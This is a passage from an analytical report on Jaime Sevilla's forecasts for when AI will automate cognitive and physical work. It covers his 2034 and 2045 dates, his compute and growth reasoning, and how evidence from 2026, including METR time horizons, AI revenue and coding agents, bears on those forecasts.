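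Erdil said that rapid improvement in agency would change his mind. Coding agents have since spread quickly, at least inside the labs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* includes an October 2026 finding that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of them, at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. But coding is one of the easiest kinds of work to check automatically, so this growth is weaker evidence about the office jobs that Erdil was forecasting.

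Both men shared Sevilla's view that compute would grow quickly until about 2030 and then slow down, and that better algorithms depend partly on having the compute to test them, so their forecasts have a similar shape. Erdil agreed that the next five years were the most likely five-year period for AI to transform the economy, even though his median was decades away. In the forecast Sevilla and Edelman made that September, the most likely date is also well before the median.

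Erdil also used evolution, but as a guide to how hard the problem might be rather than as an upper limit. He gave a 20–25% chance that AI would match the human brain by the end of the decade, with roughly 10³⁰ FLOP, if compute is what matters most. Sevilla's distribution gives 40% at that point for an AI colleague. Erdil then lowered his figure to about 15% because he doubted that compute is what matters most. By his estimate, a brain uses about 10²⁴ FLOP as it develops, and the largest models had already used more than that without matching the brain.

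## What dates has he given since 2025, and how are they holding up?

Sevilla made his clearest statements on timing in 2025. He gave a median in an April post on X, then a mode and a full scenario in the September podcast with Edelman.

| Where and when | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| X, April 2025 | Roughly full automation of society | Median 2045 |
| Podcast, September 2025 | AI can do every mental task as cheaply as a person | Mode 2034 |
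| Podcast, September 2025 | The economy grows about 10% a year | By 2035 in his modal scenario |
| Podcast, September 2025 | AI and robots can replace nearly all human labour | By 2040 in his modal scenario |

He wrote the X post while people were arguing about Mechanize, the startup that former Epoch employees had just launched. Dyos (2025) reported on the backlash in *A tech founder is getting skewered online after announcing his startup aims*. Sevilla didn't define full automation in the post, but a society's work includes physical work, so the 2045 date fits the last row of the table better than the second. He also expected "very significant benefits by 2030".

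In the podcast, Edelman gave 2035 for full cognitive automation, with a 90% confidence interval from 2027 to 2045 or 2050. After "a little bit of thinking", Sevilla gave 2034, without an interval. At the end he said his median was "potentially a decade later than this". If "this" meant 2034, his median for cognitive work was about 2044. But he had just summed up the whole scenario, and adding a decade to all of it would put his median for nearly all labour at 2050, five years later than in the X post. He may have become more cautious since April, or ten years may have been the most he had in mind. So a mid-2040s median for cognitive work is an inference, and may be a few years too late.

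Epoch's transcript leaves out nearly all the speakers' names, so the attributions here are also inferred from context, not from the recording. It is fairly clear who gave each of the two dates, because Sevilla was the host and the person he questioned answered 2035. Some of the exchanges about robots are harder to attribute.

### How he reached 2034

Sevilla called his method very crude. He started from the 10²⁹ FLOP that he and Edelman expected the largest training run to use by 2030, and compared the jump from 2025's models to a model trained with that much compute with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thought such a model could solve open problems in mathematics and physics and write all the code that people write now, but that a long tail of mental tasks would still be out of its reach. His examples were fine motor control, keeping track of a strategic situation and staying coherent over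 a long plan, though he didn't want listeners to make much of them. He guessed that these tasks would need up to a hundred times more compute, and that developers might have it by 2034.

That comes to 10³¹ FLOP, exactly the midpoint of the range he gave Filan in 2024. His view of how much compute AI needs had apparently not changed much, but the date was new.

The comparison with GPT-4 is loose. By the pair's own figures, GPT-4 took about 10,000 times more compute than GPT-2, while 10²⁹ FLOP is only about 200 times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. The four years from 2030 to 2034 are also a guess. For a hundredfold increase in that time, compute would have to grow 3.2x a year, which is only a mild slowdown.

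Edelman's rule of thumb, which Sevilla named "Yafah Math", could imply a much sharper slowdown. She assumed that investors will put in about ten times AI's current revenue each year, and that each tenfold increase in infrastructure takes a year longer than the last. If the first step takes one year and starts in 2030, the second ends in 2033 and Sevilla's date holds. If the first step starts in 2025, the third ends in 2031 and the fifth in 2040. Edelman called her numbers very approximate, and improving chips would reduce the number of steps.

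### Three periods up to 2040

Sevilla divided the scenario into three periods. In the first, which lasts until about 2030, companies keep moving money into AI and compute keeps growing quickly. AI revenue reaches several hundred billion dollars a year, and US economic growth rises from about 2% to about 4%.

From 2030 to 2035, each further order of magnitude takes longer to plan, pay for and build, but AI has become so useful that companies keep building. By 2035, it can do all mental work, AI companies earn trillions of dollars, and the world economy grows by 10% a year or more.

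After 2035, companies mass-produce robots and AI comes to drive the whole economy. Growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning the growth rate rises as the economy expands. Sevilla said their models break down at this point, and Edelman said that by 2040 her forecasting "goes bananas".

Sevilla was least sure about the transition from the first period to the second. He could imagine progress slowing radically around 2030, or automation raising growth, which would fund still more AI. He hesitated to say which was more likely.

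### Does his growth rule give 10%?

Sevilla's rule of thumb is that AI has to take over about 1% of the tasks people do in a given year to add one percentage point to economic growth that year. This is reasonable if the people who did those tasks move to equally valuable work, since the economy then keeps the old output and gains whatever they produce next. To hold growth at the higher rate, AI has to take over another 1% each following year.

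Under this rule, automating remote work alone would not produce 10% annual growth over the decade he suggested. Remote work takes up about 30% of American working time, so automating it evenly over that decade would add 3 points a year to normal growth of about 2%, for a total of 5%. Growth of 10% would require AI to take over 8% of tasks a year, which would use up the remote tasks in less than four years.

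The rest has to come from other gains. Edelman expected far more work to be done on a task once AI could do it. New technology could also arrive faster. Sevilla thought an economy growing 6–10% a year would be changing about three times as fast as today's, so the next ten years would bring as much new technology as the thirty years since 1995.

Sevilla and Edelman both expected a lot of unemployment, which would work against this. If AI takes someone's job and they never find another, the economy produces the same amount, only more cheaply. Edelman had a separate doubt about the rule. She could be persuaded that AI would have to automate much more than a few percent of tasks before growth rose noticeably.

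### Why robots hold back growth

Sevilla's main concern about automating physical work was the number of robots required, and he didn't expect software to be the obstacle. Matching what billions of people do with their hands would take something like billions of robots.

Edelman thought people could fill some of the gap. An AI could watch through a phone camera and show an untrained worker exactly what to do, which would turn many skilled manual jobs into unskilled ones and greatly enlarge the industrial workforce. Sevilla guessed that moving workers into these jobs might raise robot production by 50% at most, because factories would still have the same number of machines.

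They put the price of a humanoid robot that works less well than a person at $100,000 to $1 million. At $100,000 each, $100 billion buys a million robots and $10 trillion buys 100 million. Edelman imagined companies starting with $100 billion, seeing it pay off and scaling up over about three years. On that basis, Sevilla's summary was that hundreds of millions to billions of robots would be at work by 2038. The upper end would require much cheaper robots, since a billion at $100,000 each would cost $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual output.

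One argument for a slow build-up rested on a mistake. Someone, probably Sevilla, said that the world makes about 100,000 cars a year, but it makes tens of millions. That suggests an industry of that size could build enough robots, although carmakers took decades to grow so large.

### More researchers and smarter ones

Edelman thought growth could also take off once AI can do research, because scientific labour could then rise a thousandfold almost at once. She first said some fields might skip ahead a decade or two, then settled on closer to three years for an average field.

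Sevilla admitted that he had no rigorous argument against this. His intuition was that there is a limit to how well anyone can choose the next experiment, and that a million scientists working on the choice would soon reach it. Edelman replied that the scientists could run a million different experiments.

He had similar doubts about how much greater intelligence would speed things up. He guessed that if everyone alive were as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, the world might move twice as fast, but not a hundred times as fast.

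He expected AI research in particular to stay gradual mainly because, as he had told Filan, algorithmic progress depends on compute for experiments. Edelman agreed that this was most likely. But she said that if researchers turn out not to need much compute for experiments, automating them would lead to superintelligence almost immediately, and the ending of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, would be basically correct. Much of the gap between 2034 and the far earlier dates other forecasters give comes from disagreement about how much compute these experiments need.

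### His articles since the podcast

Sevilla does not appear to have published a new arrival date in 2026. His recent articles for Epoch AI are about what AI costs and what limits its growth, and some have implications for timing.

In October 2025, Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated that OpenAI already had enough compute to run tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. At that point, the models' limited abilities were a bigger constraint than the supply of chips. Later that month, Sevilla and Anton Troynikov described how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. That makes local power shortages less likely to stop training runs from growing before 2030.

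By May 2026 chip supply had become a bigger worry. Luke Emberson and Sevilla found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to generate them. Rental prices also reflect this shortage. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a July episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin said the cost of renting an H100, a chip from 2022, had risen 50% since December. Full cognitive automation requires AI to be as cheap as a person, so a lasting shortage could delay it even if the models were good enough. But high prices also give companies a reason to build more data centres, which would eventually relieve the shortage.

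### Mathematics and code

Edelman wanted the scenario on record so that people could check it after two years. She warned that by then AI would look far more impressive even if progress were slow, and that people would be tempted to take any striking result as a sign that progress was ahead of schedule.

Sevilla predicted that by 2030 AI would have basically solved one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with mathematicians pointing it in the right direction and AI doing most of the work. He called the prediction bold, and a result of that kind came within ten months.

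By July 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Sevilla had predicted this kind of result, and it came years before his deadline. Wiblin counted it among the year's seven main pieces of evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Sevilla had expected such a result from a model trained on about 10²⁹ FLOP, but the largest runs with public estimates in 2026 used about 10²⁷. AI may therefore have needed far less compute for this kind of work than he thought, which is some reason to move his 2034 date earlier. That reason is limited, because a computer can check a proof, and Sevilla had already predicted that AI would do best in fields with objectively right answers. His date depends on the tasks that remain hard after AI has mastered those fields.

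Sevilla's prediction about code is holding up similarly. He expected AI to write most code by 2030, with software engineers still reviewing most of it. Edelman thought this review would soon become pointless, because people would keep flagging mistakes that weren't mistakes. According to Wiblin, Anthropic said by mid-2026 that Claude was writing 80% of the company's code. Other companies are buying the same tools. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, noted that Anthropic's coding agent reached $2.5 billion in annualised revenue nine months after its release. Neither figure shows that AI writes most of the world's code, but the prediction still has four years to go.

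### Compute and revenue

Edelman thought in 2025 that training compute would soon stop growing 5x a year. Much of that growth had come from longer training runs, and she didn't expect companies to train for much longer than three to six months. A longer run delays the product, and a company that starts later can use better chips and methods. Once runs stopped getting longer, she expected compute to grow 2.5x to 3x a year. Sevilla objected that companies were building giant clusters to train giant models, but he partly accepted her view.

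Public estimates so far support Edelman. GPT-6 Astra took about twice as much compute as Grok 4, which came out more than a year earlier. Two models are weak evidence of a trend, and companies may have larger ones that they haven't released.

Reaching 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2030 would now take growth of about 3.2x a year. New AI computing capacity is growing 2.5x a year, though Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported no statistically significant slowdown since 2024. If the largest training run grew at that rate, it would use about 4×10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. A company could close that gap by devoting a larger share of its chips to one run. The first step towards 2034 therefore still looks possible, but with less margin than before.

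AI companies' revenue is well ahead of the scenario. Sevilla thought it could double every year until 2030. At that rate, starting from, say, $25 billion in 2025, it would have reached $200 billion in 2028. Wiblin expected OpenAI and Anthropic together to pass $200 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. If investment follows revenue, as Edelman supposed, this faster growth makes a slowdown before 2030 less likely.

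### METR and the AI Futures Project

METR, which tests AI models, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. According to Wiblin, this time horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. By July 2026 the best models often completed tasks that would take a person 12 to 24 hours, and METR had run out of tasks hard enough to measure them properly. If the horizon kept doubling every four months from 24 hours, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year, in the second half of 2028.

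The AI Futures Project considers this trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. It is weaker evidence about other work. As Wiblin pointed out, METR's tasks are cleanly specified, and software is probably what AI does best. The people whose times METR uses are also new to each task. Someone who knew the code well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, but at the current doubling rate, even a tenfold correction would delay the trend by only about a year.

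Reliability is a more serious problem. By METR's rule of thumb, a model with a 50% success rate on a group of tasks always completes about a third of them, sometimes completes another third and never completes the rest. More attempts help with the tasks it sometimes completes, but a company can't lay off its staff while AI always fails at a third of their work.

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also thought that the spread of coding agents might be an even bigger shift than the growth in time horizons. Wiblin was more cautious about what this means for AI research, because coding is only one part of that work and takes up less of the staff's time as AI does more of it. The messier tasks that remain could take many years longer to automate.

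If AI speeds up research without a matching increase in compute, that will count against Sevilla's reason for expecting gradual progress. Epoch's capabilities index shows a hint of acceleration. Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models, but Bogaart and colleagues cautioned that this was a single data point.

### Epoch's own tasks

Epoch's staff have also tried to measure the long tail of tasks that Sevilla had in mind. In *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a staff member gave odds that AI would complete some of their own tasks well enough for the result to be usable. One task was moving an article from Google Docs to Substack and Epoch's website. An AI browser had transferred some of the text but handled the footnotes badly. The staff member gave AI a 10% chance of completing the whole task by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by mid-2028.

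Another task was to rebuild the interactive web page for Epoch's economic model of AI automation. The AI had to work alone on every task but one, for which it got two rounds of comments. The author added that the odds weren't a prediction of losing the job by early 2029.

These odds are more relevant to the 2034 date than the geometry result is, because they concern ordinary office work and count a task as done only if the author would want to use the AI's output. They fit Sevilla's expectation that AI would master mathematics and code before some other mental work, but they are one person's guesses about a few tasks. They are also a poor guide to when AI will be able to do the rest of the job, since it could do every task on the list and still not replace the author.
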